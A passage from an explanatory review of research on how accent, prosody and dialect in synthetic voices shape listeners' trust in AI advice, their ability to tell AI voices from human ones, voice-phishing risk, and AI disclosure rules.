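The follow-up is weak evidence that people can rate an accented voice lower and still act on its information in the same way. With only 13 people per voice, it could easily have missed a real difference in decisions. Distrustful listeners also had little alternative to the forecast, because the chart had no temperature scale and anyone who ignored the Indian voice would have had to guess. The woman in Leeds, by contrast, can ring a pharmacist. Every forecast described its data correctly, so the experiment tested how well people used good information but not whether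 they would have accepted bad information.

### Right and wrong advice in different accents

Few if any researchers have given people both right and wrong spoken advice in several accents and recorded whether they followed it. This was still true in 2025 and 2026, when synthetic voices had become good enough to make such an experiment fairly easy.

Experiments need to include both right and wrong advice, as a study of another feature of AI systems shows. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. In one version, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. In another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The second version made people more willing to follow the AI (the bias measure c fell from −0.31 to −0.56) but hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong (sensitivity, d′, rose only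 from 0.31 to 0.38).

The second version still led to more good decisions because most of the advice was right. People followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in about 67% of cases, compared with 62% with the first version. A study that reported only this overall rate would miss the increase in overreliance.

An experiment of this kind on accents would have to be large. Judging by the precision of their results, Basoah and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points with 399 people and ten questions per variety. If a quarter of the advice were wrong, only two or three of those ten questions would measure overreliance, so detecting a five-point gap would require many more people or questions. The experiment would also need several speakers for each accent, to avoid the problem that weakened the Liverpool result. To better reflect how people use assistants,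 it should let participants check the advice elsewhere, but make checking take time, and some participants should never learn whether the advice was right.

The evidence that accents change people's impressions of an AI is much stronger than the evidence that they change what people do. The investment games come closest to showing misplaced reliance, but in them people invested less with the prestige-accented agent when it was mean. Basoah and colleagues found a small shift towards standard English, but their study used written suggestions that contained no answers. The road-salting follow-up found no clear effect of accent on decisions and was too small to rule one out. So there is no good evidence either way on whether the newsreader voice would make the woman in Leeds more likely to follow wrong advice about ibuprofen.

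A small effect could still matter for a product with many users. In Basoah and colleagues' experiment, standard English raised acceptance by 3.5 percentage points. If a change of voice had the same effect for an assistant that gave wrong advice to 100,000 people, another 3,500 of them would follow it.

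## Experiments on pitch, pace and confidence in a voice

The newsreader voice in Leeds could answer the ibuprofen question briskly and let its pitch fall at the end, or it could slow down, say "um" before the name of the drug and finish on a rise. The accent and the advice would be the same, but the woman would probably think the second version sounded less sure. Prosody might therefore affect what she does at least as much as accent, and designers can change it without changing the speaker.

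### The cues to certainty

According to the research reviewed in *From Delays to Densities* (2024), speakers sound more confident when they talk faster and louder, pause less, and use a lower or falling pitch. The same cues make synthetic speech sound more confident. Fillers such as "um" and "uh" suggest doubt.

Vocal cues to confidence, such as pitch and pace, usually occur together, so they are hard to test one at a time. An actor who tries to sound doubtful may slow down, raise his pitch and add pauses all at once, and may exaggerate them. To separate the cues, researchers can use software to stretch a recording or change its pitch or loudness without changing the words or the speaker, though large changes sound artificial. They can also use a text-to-speech system with settings for pace, pitch and fillers to generate different versions of the same sentence.

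### One pattern for certainty and honesty

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, used the first approach but did not decide in advance which changes to test. They recorded a man and a woman saying ten invented words that could pass for French, such as "vagio" and "bodou". Software then varied the pitch, loudness and duration at random within each word. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of these recordings. Each pair had the same speaker and word, so the two recordings differed only in the random changes. Listeners picked the recording that sounded more certain in one session and the one that sounded more like a lie in another, a week apart.

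The researchers then compared each listener's chosen and rejected recordings at successive points in the word. This method, called reverse correlation, shows which sound pattern guided people's choices even if they can't describe it.

The patterns for certainty and honesty were almost the same. Words sounded more reliable when they fell in pitch, started louder, were spoken faster, and varied less in pitch and pace. Average pitch made no difference. Listeners judged the same recording both more certain and more honest in 61.4% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That is fairly high given that listeners who heard the same pair twice in one session repeated their choice only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty.

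The team then applied these patterns to recordings for new listeners. Seventeen of 20 French speakers rated the reliable pattern as more certain, and none did the opposite. Groups of 22 English and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French gave similar ratings. But when the researchers told another 20 people that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing, eight thought the hesitant pattern sounded more like lying, seven thought the confident pattern did, and five heard no clear difference. A confident tone can thus count against a speaker whom listeners suspect of bluffing. Users who assume that a company made its assistant sound confident might discount its tone in the same way.

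Goupil and colleagues think the pattern began as a side effect of mental effort. People who struggle to find an answer speak more slowly and less evenly, even when nobody is listening. If so, tone of voice normally gives listeners some information about how well a speaker knows something.

An accent can interfere with these cues. Goupil and colleagues point out that their results may not hold for dialects in which ordinary statements often end on a rise. Many people in Glasgow speak this way. The woman in Leeds might hear doubt in a Glasgow voice where a Glaswegian would hear none, regardless of her opinion of Scots. Some of the differences that rating experiments attribute to accent could therefore come from melody.

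### Confident and doubtful speakers in three accents

Jiang, Gossack-Keenan and Pell (2020), in *To believe or not to believe?*, varied both accent and tone. English-speaking Canadians in Montreal heard statements they could not check, such as "She has access to the building". The speakers had Canadian, Australian or Québécois French accents and used a confident or doubtful tone. The analysis covered 41 listeners, who rated how much they believed each speaker on a scale from 1 to 5.

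Tone affected how believable listeners found the speakers far more than accent did. Listeners rated Canadian speakers 2.11 points more believable in a confident tone than in a doubtful one, and speakers with the other accents about 1.4 to 1.5 points more believable. In the confident tone, they believed the Australians about as much as the Canadians, and the Québécois 0.13 points less than the Canadians. In the doubtful tone, they believed the Canadians about 0.6 points less than the other speakers.

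A confident tone didn't quite remove the disadvantage of a foreign accent, but the remaining disadvantage was tiny. McGill University, describing a related brain-imaging study from the same laboratory, reported that people are less likely to believe accented speakers unless the speakers sound confident. The 2020 results look different, because the foreign accent was a disadvantage only when the speakers sounded confident.

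The recordings may explain this. In a pilot test, 18 other listeners rated how confident the speakers sounded. The Canadians scored 4.41 out of 5 when they tried to sound confident and 1.81 when they tried to sound doubtful, compared with 3.33 and 2.08 for the Québécois speakers. The Québécois speakers sounded less sure in the confident tone and less doubtful in the doubtful one, and the ratings of belief followed the same pattern. Doubts about competence are an unlikely explanation, because listeners rated the speakers with both other accents as more competent than the Canadians. They rated the Québécois speakers lower for social status, which might have contributed to the small gap in belief in the confident tone but can't explain why listeners believed the Canadians least in the doubtful one.

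Either the accented speakers expressed confidence and doubt less strongly, or Canadians found their tone harder to read. The experiment had only one man and one woman per accent, so it can't show which. If tone is harder to read in an unfamiliar accent, some users would be more likely than others to miss a warning that an assistant gave through a doubtful tone.

### Hesitation in synthetic speech

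Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues tested these cues in *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), using a synthetic voice trained on an Irish English speaker's unscripted speech. They wrote eight sentences beginning "I think" and generated 27 versions of each, combining three pitches and three speeds with an "uh" at the start, in the middle or not at all. The analysis used ratings from 34 people on a scale from very hesitant to very confident.

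The effects of pace, pitch and "uh" added up. The voice sounded most confident when it was fast and low-pitched with no "uh", and least confident when it was slow and high-pitched with an "uh" in the middle, as in "I think that's the more uh, accurate version". The "uh" made the biggest difference. The effect of average pitch seems to conflict with Goupil's result, but Kirkland and colleagues note that their system may sometimes have raised the average by ending a sentence with rising pitch. Listeners may have been responding to that rise.

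*Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023) found that hesitation also makes a synthetic voice seem less competent. In one experiment with short science lectures, 16 people rated a fluent version 5.69 out of 7 for competence and a version with eight repetitions only 3.38. Several of the repetitions were of a kind unusual in everyday speech, such as "in, in this lecture". Another 16 people heard the same lectures with a brief apology for being nervous, and they rated the fluent version 5.13 and the hesitant one 4.81. The groups were small, but the apology seems to have given listeners another explanation for the stumbling.

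An assistant's hesitation helps listeners only if it occurs more often in wrong answers than in right ones. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes systems that add "uh" and "um" to sound more natural. Users who hear these fillers equally often in right and wrong answers may learn to ignore them, or may think less of the assistant whether or not its answers are right.

### Which voices sound trustworthy

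*Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) compared six human speakers with six voices from Narakeet, a text-to-speech service. Each set had one male and one female voice for each of three ethnic groups: White, Black and South Asian. The synthetic voices had British, Nigerian and Indian accents. All the voices spoke three everyday sentences, such as "Hi, the shops are still open". The human speakers recorded each sentence twice, first in their natural tone and then while trying to sound trustworthy. The 180 listeners, all in the UK and 60 from each ethnic group, rated the voices for trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

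The synthetic voices scored about 0.9 points higher than people speaking naturally. When the people tried to sound trustworthy, the overall difference disappeared. Only the White human speakers then scored higher than the synthetic voices.

Listeners rated White speakers as more trustworthy only in the human recordings, although the preference is called consistent in the paper's abstract. In those recordings, White speakers scored 0.77 points higher than Black speakers and 0.53 higher than South Asian speakers. Among the synthetic voices, the three groups' averages differed by at most about 0.02 points. The synthetic result fits the finding that an Indian-accented Siri lost little trust, but not the road-salting study, in which listeners gave Indian voices lower trust ratings. With only two voices per group, none of these comparisons is conclusive.

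The researchers also measured the sound of each recording and tested which features went with higher ratings:

| Measure | What it describes | Value that went with higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Time taken to say the sentence | Shorter |
| Mean pitch | How high the voice is on average | Higher |
| Pitch variability | How much the pitch moves | No clear link |
| Jitter | Tiny irregularities in pitch | Lower |
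| Shimmer | Tiny irregularities in loudness | Lower |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Amount of clear tone relative to noise | Lower |
| Cepstral peak prominence | Clarity and resonance, as opposed to breathiness | Lower |
| Long-term average spectrum, mean | Average energy across sound frequencies | Higher |
| Long-term average spectrum, spread and slope | How that energy varies with frequency | No clear link |

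These findings are a limited guide to making a voice sound trustworthy. The measurements come from 54 recordings of 12 voices, and the analysis allowed for differences between listeners but not between speakers. All six people also raised their pitch when they tried to sound trustworthy, so listeners may have been responding to something else that changed at the same time, such as friendliness.

Other studies report conflicting results for several of these features. Schirmer, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Angry, old, male*, also linked trust with faster speech, but with lower pitch and more jitter and shimmer. The review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* found that in English-language studies, people who rated voices on a scale favoured higher pitch, while those who chose between two voices favoured lower pitch. Results in other languages were mixed.

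Even the preference for fast speech may not extend to behaviour. In *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (Torre, White and colleagues, 2023), people playing the investment game trusted a partner more when the partner spoke relatively slowly. Speeding up an assistant to improve its trust ratings might therefore make people less willing to act on its advice. People in the study also trusted a partner with a standard accent more, and this effect lasted even as they learned how the partner behaved. In the 2018 games, by contrast, accent made almost no difference to how much people invested overall.

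### Cheerful, neutral and gloomy assistants

The emotion in a voice can also affect trust. For *Building Trust Through Voice*, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine using a voice assistant to check product reviews. Each person heard one kind of synthetic voice. Good reviews were read in a cheerful or neutral tone, and bad ones in a sad, frustrated or neutral tone.

People found the cheerful and neutral voices about equally attractive, and both more attractive than the negative ones. Those who found a voice more attractive also trusted the assistant more. Pias and colleagues conclude that tone affects trust through attractiveness, but the same people rated both, so trust could equally have made the voice seem more attractive. The study also included no bad reviews in a cheerful tone, so it is hard to separate the effect of a cheerful voice from that of good news.

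The comments on the neutral voice may matter more for advice. One participant felt that it "was giving more factual statements, rather than opinions", although a product review is an opinion. A flat delivery can apparently make a claim sound better established than it is, even when no one has tried to make the voice sound confident.

### A voice that sounds sure of everything

People often hesitate when they struggle for an answer. Text-to-speech software doesn't, because a wrong sentence is no harder to turn into sound than a right one. If an assistant wrongly told the woman in Leeds that ibuprofen was safe with her tablets, it could sound as fluent as when it told her the time. Her habit of listening for doubt, which is useful with a pharmacist, would not help her notice the error.

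The wording of an answer often gives little warning of errors either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often answers were wrong when the model used strongly confident wording. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was wrong in 15% of these answers across languages, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Two versions of Meta's Llama were wrong in 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it hedged, while the Llama models were no more accurate. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates, but they show that confident wording doesn't guarantee accuracy.

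### Matching tone to the chance of being right

An obvious remedy is to make the voice sound doubtful when the answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users can't judge the answers themselves, and they accept 90% of those in a confident tone and 60% of those in a doubtful one. The table compares three voices:

| Voice | Right answers users accept, out of 80 | Wrong answers users accept, out of 20 |
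|---|---|---|
| Always confident | 72 | 18 |
| Doubtful on 25 answers chosen at random | 66 | 16.5 |
| Doubtful on 25 answers, 15 of them wrong | 69 | 13.5 |

Random doubt only makes users more cautious. They accept right and wrong answers at the same lower rate, so the bias measure c rises while sensitivity, d′, stays at zero. Doubt that tracks accuracy raises d′ to about 0.6, because users reject wrong answers more often than right ones. But the third voice still gives five wrong answers in a confident tone, and users who have learned to rely on that tone may check those answers less.

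To build the third voice, a designer needs a good estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Asking the model may not be the best way to get one. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four language models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. A voice controlled by stated confidence could therefore sound sure mainly when the model was ready to answer, even if the answer was wrong.

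The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers are a better basis for its tone of voice than the confidence it states. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared how well several measures of confidence were calibrated on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. A measure is well calibrated if answers given with, say, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The internal probabilities were best calibrated, followed by how consistently the model gave the same answer, then confidence expressed in words, and finally confidence stated as a number. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages, so a tone based on these measures might be less reliable for people who use an assistant in another language.

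Listeners also have to interpret the tone correctly. In the road-salting experiment, Stokes and colleagues used pauses, slower speech and slightly lower pitch on key words to convey that the forecast was uncertain. But lower pitch made Kirkland's synthetic voice sound more confident, so some of these cues may have worked against each other. Stokes and colleagues compared this speech with text and charts, not with speech in a plain tone, so their results can't show whether the cues helped. A speaker can also be sure of an uncertain forecast, as when a meteorologist is confident that the chance of ice is one in three.

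Most of the evidence on whether users would rely on such a voice more wisely comes from work on expressed confidence in general, rather than on tone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Random doubt has the same effect in the table. The paper also describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence affected whether people thought it was right, but the accuracy they had seen had more effect on whether they accepted its answers. An assistant's tone might therefore matter most for new users and on questions where people never learn the outcome.

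A doubtful tone could also make speech easier to remember. Listeners in Goupil's study remembered invented words slightly better when they heard them in the unreliable pattern, perhaps because the pattern caught their attention. If the same happens with real advice, people might remember a wrong answer after forgetting that it sounded hesitant.

Even when an AI's doubtful tone matches its actual uncertainty, it helps only if users have something better to rely on. In one study covered by the same 2026 summary, people's decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the questions on which the AI had low confidence. The woman in Leeds may know no more than her assistant about ibuprofen and blood pressure, but a doubtful tone could still help her if it prompted her to ring the pharmacist.

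## Experiments on whether listeners take a dialect-speaking AI for a human

The woman in Leeds knows that her phone's assistant is a machine, but she may not realise she is talking to one when a caller with a friendly Yorkshire accent rings from her pharmacy about her blood-pressure tablets. If she takes the caller for a person, she won't wonder whether software made up the advice, or be as cautious as she might be with a machine. The accent could therefore also affect her trust by leading her to mistake an AI for a person.

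### Telling AI voices from human ones

People often fail to recognise AI voices even in standard accents. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted fake recordings about 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested listeners on voice clones from a commercial service and found that they answered correctly about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

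Whether listeners take an AI voice for a human depends heavily on the type of AI voice. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked British listeners to judge whether voices were human or AI. Nearly all the voices had American or standard southern British accents. One group of 50 listeners heard 40 human voices and 40 generic voices generated by ElevenLabs' software. Another group heard the same 40 human voices and clones of them, each made from about four minutes of speech. A third group heard all three kinds.

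The signal detection measures used for advice also work here. H is now the share of human voices listeners call human, F is the share of AI voices they call human, and a negative c means they lean towards answering "human".

| Comparison | Human voices called human | AI voices called human | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and generic AI voices | 81% | 41% | 1.30 | −0.38 |
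| People and clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| People and clones, with generic voices also in the test | 72% | 70% | 0.13 | −0.65 |

Listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from human ones, and they tended to answer "human" even when the voices had no regional dialect. A study of dialect therefore has to show that dialect adds to this existing bias. The bias also depends on the other voices in the test. Listeners judged the same human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when they were clones.

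The first two groups rated every voice for trustworthiness from 0 to 100 before Lavan and colleagues told them that some voices were artificial. Generic AI voices scored 57.9 and human voices 53.8. Ratings for cloned and human voices did not differ significantly. So listeners trust an AI voice no less than a human one, at least in ratings, when nobody has told them that it is artificial.

### Scottish Standard English and Dundonian Scots

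Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, tested whether dialect affects listeners' judgement of a voice as human or AI. For *Eh? Aye!* (2025), Kirk used recordings of men speaking Scottish Standard English, which is standard English in a Scottish accent, and Dundonian Scots, the dialect of Dundee. According to Kirk's description of the task, each speaker's recordings were also altered to give him a new AI voice. Listeners then judged whether each original or altered recording was human or AI.

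The first 100 listeners, most of them Scottish, told human and AI voices apart better than chance, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two varieties. However, they were biased towards answering "human", mainly for Dundonian voices. A second group of 100 people, from southern and eastern England, were less able to tell the voices apart. They were also biased towards "human", but more evenly across the two varieties.

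A simple accuracy score could hide the Scottish result. In an invented example, listeners have a d′ of 0.3 for both varieties, and c is 0 for Scottish Standard English and −0.4 for Dundonian. They would sort about 56% of recordings correctly in either variety, but 60% of the AI voices would pass as human in Dundonian, compared with 44% in Scottish Standard English. The extra mistakes don't lower the overall score much, because the bias toward answering "human" also makes listeners right more often about real Dundonians.

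### Why a dialect might sound human

Kirk's explanation is that people don't expect machines to speak a minority or non-standard dialect, because they have rarely heard one do so and many have struggled to make voice technology understand them. In Quinn's interview, *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, Kirk asks of someone in that position, "why would you expect it to speak like you?" Kirk calls this belief MINDSET, short for "Minority, Indigenous, Non-standard, and Dialect-Shaped Expectations of Technology". It is a role expectation learned from devices. The people interviewed for *It's not a representation of me* who had never heard an AI voice with their own accent fit this account, as do those who recognised AI speech by its slow delivery and flat intonation.

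Software quality could also produce differences between dialects. If the software had made more convincing voices in Dundonian, Scottish listeners should have found it harder to tell human from AI in that dialect. They did not find it significantly harder, although the experiment could have missed a small difference. The software also worked by changing the speaker's voice in real dialect speech, so it did not have to produce Dundonian from text.

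Alternatively, the Dundonian recordings may have sounded livelier or more casual than the standard ones, both before and after the software altered them. That would make listeners say "human" more often without changing their sensitivity. English listeners should then have favoured "human" for Dundonian voices about as much as Scots did, unless they missed cues that Scots noticed. Their bias differed less between the two dialects, which counts against this explanation.

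Familiarity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lavan and colleagues found that their British listeners judged British voices human more often than American ones, and suggested that this was because the listeners knew the accent better. Kirk's account predicts the same result, since many people expect AI to sound American. Familiarity explains Kirk's own results less well, because the Scottish listeners presumably hear Scottish Standard English all the time and still showed the bias mainly for Dundonian. However, they may have felt more solidarity with the local dialect, and a voice that seems like "one of us" may also seem more human.

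The English results also complicate Kirk's account. Few people in southern England have probably heard a machine speak Dundonian, so we might expect them to share the Scots' bias. Perhaps they had rarely heard a machine with any Scottish accent and found both varieties equally unlikely. Researchers could separate expectation from familiarity by comparing two dialects that listeners hear every day, only one of which they also hear from their devices.

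### Messages that change what listeners expect

If expectations cause the bias, changing them should reduce it. Kirk tested this in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026) with two experiments, each with 150 Scottish participants. Participants read a short message before judging whether voices were human or AI.

Kirk's first experiment included a positive and a negative message about AI's abilities. People who read the positive one, which explained that AI can produce authentic Scottish accents and dialects, called significantly fewer voices human. In the second experiment, a warning about the risks of AI deception had no measurable effect by itself, but it reduced "human" answers when combined with the positive message. People apparently needed to know what the technology could do before they could act on the warning.

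Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that the messages made people less inclined to answer "human" but no better at telling human from AI. Quinn, by contrast, reports that the messages nearly doubled how often people recognised synthetic voices. The two accounts may be compatible, because anyone who answers "AI" more often will recognise more AI voices and also mistake more people for machines. In the invented Dundonian example, a message that moved c from −0.4 to 0 would raise the share of AI voices recognised from 40% to 56% and the share of real Dundonians taken for machines from 29% to 44%.

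Whether that is an improvement depends on how many callers are AI. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 callers with a Dundee accent are. After the message, the listeners in the example would correctly suspect about six of them and wrongly suspect about 436 real people. These false suspicions would do little harm if listeners hung up and rang the number on their bank card, but more if they ignored a real pharmacist. Assuming that a local voice belongs to a person is sensible as long as it nearly always does, but becomes dangerous if the technology changes before listeners revise that assumption.

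A message is also fresh in people's minds when they read it just before a test, whereas they would have to remember a bank's leaflet months later, when they get an unexpected phone call.

### The communities most exposed

In most research on accent bias, the people at a disadvantage are speakers whose accents lower their ratings, but here they are listeners who trust a familiar accent too much. Speech technology has long served some communities badly, and companies saved money by leaving out their dialects. If Kirk is right, that neglect has also left these communities less prepared for a convincing fake, and so easier to deceive.

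Kirk distinguishes this risk from the better-known practice of cloning a relative's or manager's voice. Cloning requires recordings of a particular person and a target who knows that person, whereas a generic local accent could work on a whole town. Kirk told Quinn that a southern English voice might make a Scottish listener think of a scam, while a local one might suggest someone from the nearby bank branch. A human fraudster with the right accent could exploit that second reaction too, since it doesn't depend on mistaking a machine for a human.

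The experiments may overstate how easily scammers could do this, because they started with recordings of people speaking dialect. A fully automated caller would need text-to-speech that produces good Dundonian without such recordings, and local listeners might notice its mistakes, as Franconian speakers may have done with the hotel robot. People can also be good at catching human imitators. *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* reports earlier results in which listeners from Belfast, Dublin, Glasgow and north-east England had an estimated chance of about 62% to 85% of answering correctly. That skill is useless against software that disguises a genuine local speaker, because the accent is real. For now, a scammer may need a dialect speaker as well as the software, but better text-to-speech would remove that need.

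The evidence also comes from one dialect in one country. Kirk's term covers minority and Indigenous languages, but researchers would need to test separately whether their speakers show the same bias or a stronger one.

If expectations cause the bias, it should fade as companies release more regional voices. The effect of a single short message suggests it could fade quickly. However, the smallest speech communities will probably get such voices last and stay exposed longest. Poor voices could make the problem worse for a while if they taught people that machines speak dialect badly and those people then heard a good fake. Repeating the 2025 experiment every few years, with new listeners and current software, would show whether the bias is disappearing.

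More experience with AI may not make people better at recognising it, though. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), a study of scam calls, found that frequent users of AI were no better at identifying AI callers than people who never used it. Familiarity with dialect voices might therefore remove listeners' bias towards judging them human without making listeners better at telling AI voices from human ones.

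### Sorting voices and falling for fraud

Kirk's listeners only had to judge whether a voice was human, not decide whether to send it money, so the experiments can't show that a dialect voice makes fraud more successful. Kirk told Quinn that he might have "stumbled on something that maybe hasn't been utilised in a scam".

Heiding and colleagues came closer to measuring fraud, but they did not test the effect of dialect. They asked 4,100 American adults to each judge a recording or transcript of a call. The scams ranged from a fake MasterCard problem to a sister in distress. Overall, 16.5% said they would comply with the AI scam calls or were unsure, and the figure was 36.1% for the cloned voice of the sister. Participants were only saying how they would respond to an imagined call, and counting "unsure" as compliance raises both figures.

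The summary *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports that how persuasive people found the caller predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether people thought the caller was a human or an AI. The same people rated persuasiveness and said whether they would comply, so the link doesn't prove that one caused the other. But it casts doubt on the idea that people are safe once they realise a caller is a machine. A dialect might affect compliance more by making the caller persuasive than by making it seem human.

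The American listeners were also biased towards answering "AI", whereas Kirk's were biased towards "human". They correctly identified AI callers 70.3% of the time but real people only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the call. Suspicious requests may make people doubt that any caller is genuine. If so, the bias Kirk measured could shrink or disappear when a caller with a Dundee accent asks for bank details.

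A much smaller study gave a different result. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the opening seconds of scam calls, half of them in AI voices. Most listeners judged six of the eight AI clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI. They relied heavily on pauses and fillers such as "um", which the researchers had written into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may not apply to others, but it shows that hesitation can be an unreliable sign of a human speaker.

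Bhatti and colleagues also cite research on phone scams in which cues to a caller's accent and ethnicity affected how susceptible people were, and other work in which people complied despite voicing suspicion. The missing experiment would play the same simulated scam in a local dialect and a standard accent, with both human and AI callers, and record what people did.

In a Starling Bank survey cited by Abertay University, 28% of British adults said that AI voice-cloning scams had targeted them. Such surveys are unreliable because people who can't recognise a clone will miss the most convincing calls and may count ordinary scams by human callers.

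### The duty to disclose an artificial voice

If a pharmacy's system first tells a woman in Leeds that it is an AI, its Yorkshire accent can't mislead her about that. Disclosure also matters to people who lose no money. Participants in research by ADM+S, an Australian research centre, said they felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised that a voice was AI.

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (SCL, *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, 2026). They require providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the Commission's guidelines say that the disclosure should come at the first interaction, and give a spoken statement as an example for voice systems. Calling the system an "assistant"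 or putting a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. DLA Piper (2026) explains that synthetic voices must also carry marks that make their origin detectable. Listeners on the phone can't hear these marks, which are meant for software, so the spoken statement matters more to them.

US federal rules focus on consent. In 2024 the FCC, which regulates telephone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use them therefore need the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or under another exemption, and must identify who is responsible for the call, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains. In September 2024 the FCC proposed also requiring callers to disclose that the voice is AI, but *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*, a guide from CallSphere, which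 sells voice agents, still described the matter as unsettled in 2026.

Disclosure may leave the accent's other effects in place, as it did in Liu and colleagues' study. Criminals will also ignore disclosure rules. If people get used to legitimate AI callers announcing themselves, they may start to assume that a caller who doesn't is human, which would help a scammer using a convincing local AI voice.

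## Observation and interviews with users of accented AI voices

Someone who knows that a voice is artificial still has to decide how to treat it. The woman in Leeds could use her assistant like a reference book and ask only about ibuprofen. She could talk to it like a well-informed friend and mention that she also takes aspirin, or she could leave the decision to it, as she might to a doctor. The role she gives the assistant affects how it can help or mislead her, but neither a trust rating nor a count of accepted suggestions would show which role she chose. Researchers have therefore watched people work with accented voice agents and asked users what such voices mean to them.

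### Teachers and an agent called Phoenix

Prerna Ravi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 33 teachers work with a voice agent called Phoenix, and describe the sessions in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*. The teachers, most of them White and based in the United States, were attending a workshop on AI and sat in 11 small groups, each around a laptop. Phoenix spoke with a British, Indian or African American accent, using three stock voices from Microsoft. In every group, the language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote Phoenix's lines, with the same instructions to act as a peer, build on the group's ideas and keep replies to about 20 words. The researchers didn't tell the model which voice Phoenix would use, so it couldn't adjust its wording to the accent.

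Each group first discussed favourite fruits, with Phoenix arguing for grapes. They then ranked items to save from a sinking ship, and finally thought of three more that would help them survive. Afterwards, the teachers drew Phoenix as they imagined it and filled in a questionnaire. Two groups that were meant to hear the African American voice got no sound from their laptops and could only read Phoenix's words on the screen, so Ravi and colleagues treated them as a fourth condition.

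The questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly between the four conditions. F(3,27) was 0.232 (p = 0.873) for proficiency, which covered competence and reliability, while F was 1.393 for etiquette and 0.776 for personality. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and chance alone produces a value of about 1. Only 31 teachers completed the questionnaire, so the study would probably have missed even a large effect.

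The drawings differed much more:

| What teachers heard | Teachers | Drew a person | Drew a machine | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British voice | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Indian voice | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| African American voice | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| No sound | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 17 teachers who heard the Indian or African American voice, 12 drew a person. One drew a woman in a suit with a briefcase and "lawyer vibes", and another drew a bald professor in front of scientific formulae. Teachers who heard the British voice drew sound waves, transcripts and a computer with a robot's face. One compared Phoenix to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

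### Three groups on film

Ravi and colleagues filmed all the groups and describe one for each accent. The group with the British voice spent only two minutes on the fruit question and never explored what Phoenix could do. From then on, they mostly used it to look things up. They asked it whether the boat had a motor when deciding how to rank the oil, and consulted it when they couldn't choose between a mosquito net and a mirror. They liked its idea of using oil to start a fire, but usually reached agreement without asking its opinion. When one teacher thanked Phoenix, another asked, "why are you being so polite to it?"

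The group with the African American voice began by testing Phoenix with questions, and its role kept changing. They ignored it for long stretches, then consulted it as an expert on shark attacks in the Atlantic. After finishing their ranking, they read it out to Phoenix, though it had been listening all along, and waited for its approval as if it were a teacher. They swapped items on its advice. Then Phoenix got their ranking wrong and repeated the mistake after several corrections. The teachers laughed at it, called it an "idiot" and stopped engaging with it, although one of them protested that "she is trying her best".

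The group with the Indian voice included Phoenix in the conversation about fruit and asked about its reasons for liking grapes. They were unsure at first whether to consult it about the ship. Phoenix then suggested uses for plastic sheeting and pointed out that a fishing kit could help them secure gear and build a shelter. After that, they asked for its opinion directly while they were still deciding. When it said that shark attacks were rare, they put the shark repellent last.

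Ravi and colleagues conclude that accent helps to set the role people give an agent, and that this role determines how they judge its mistakes. In their account, the group treated the British-voiced Phoenix as a tool and expected little of it, so its errors did little damage. The African American-voiced Phoenix had no settled role, and the group felt let down when they relied on it as an authority. They treated the Indian-voiced Phoenix as a peer and could overlook its small failings.

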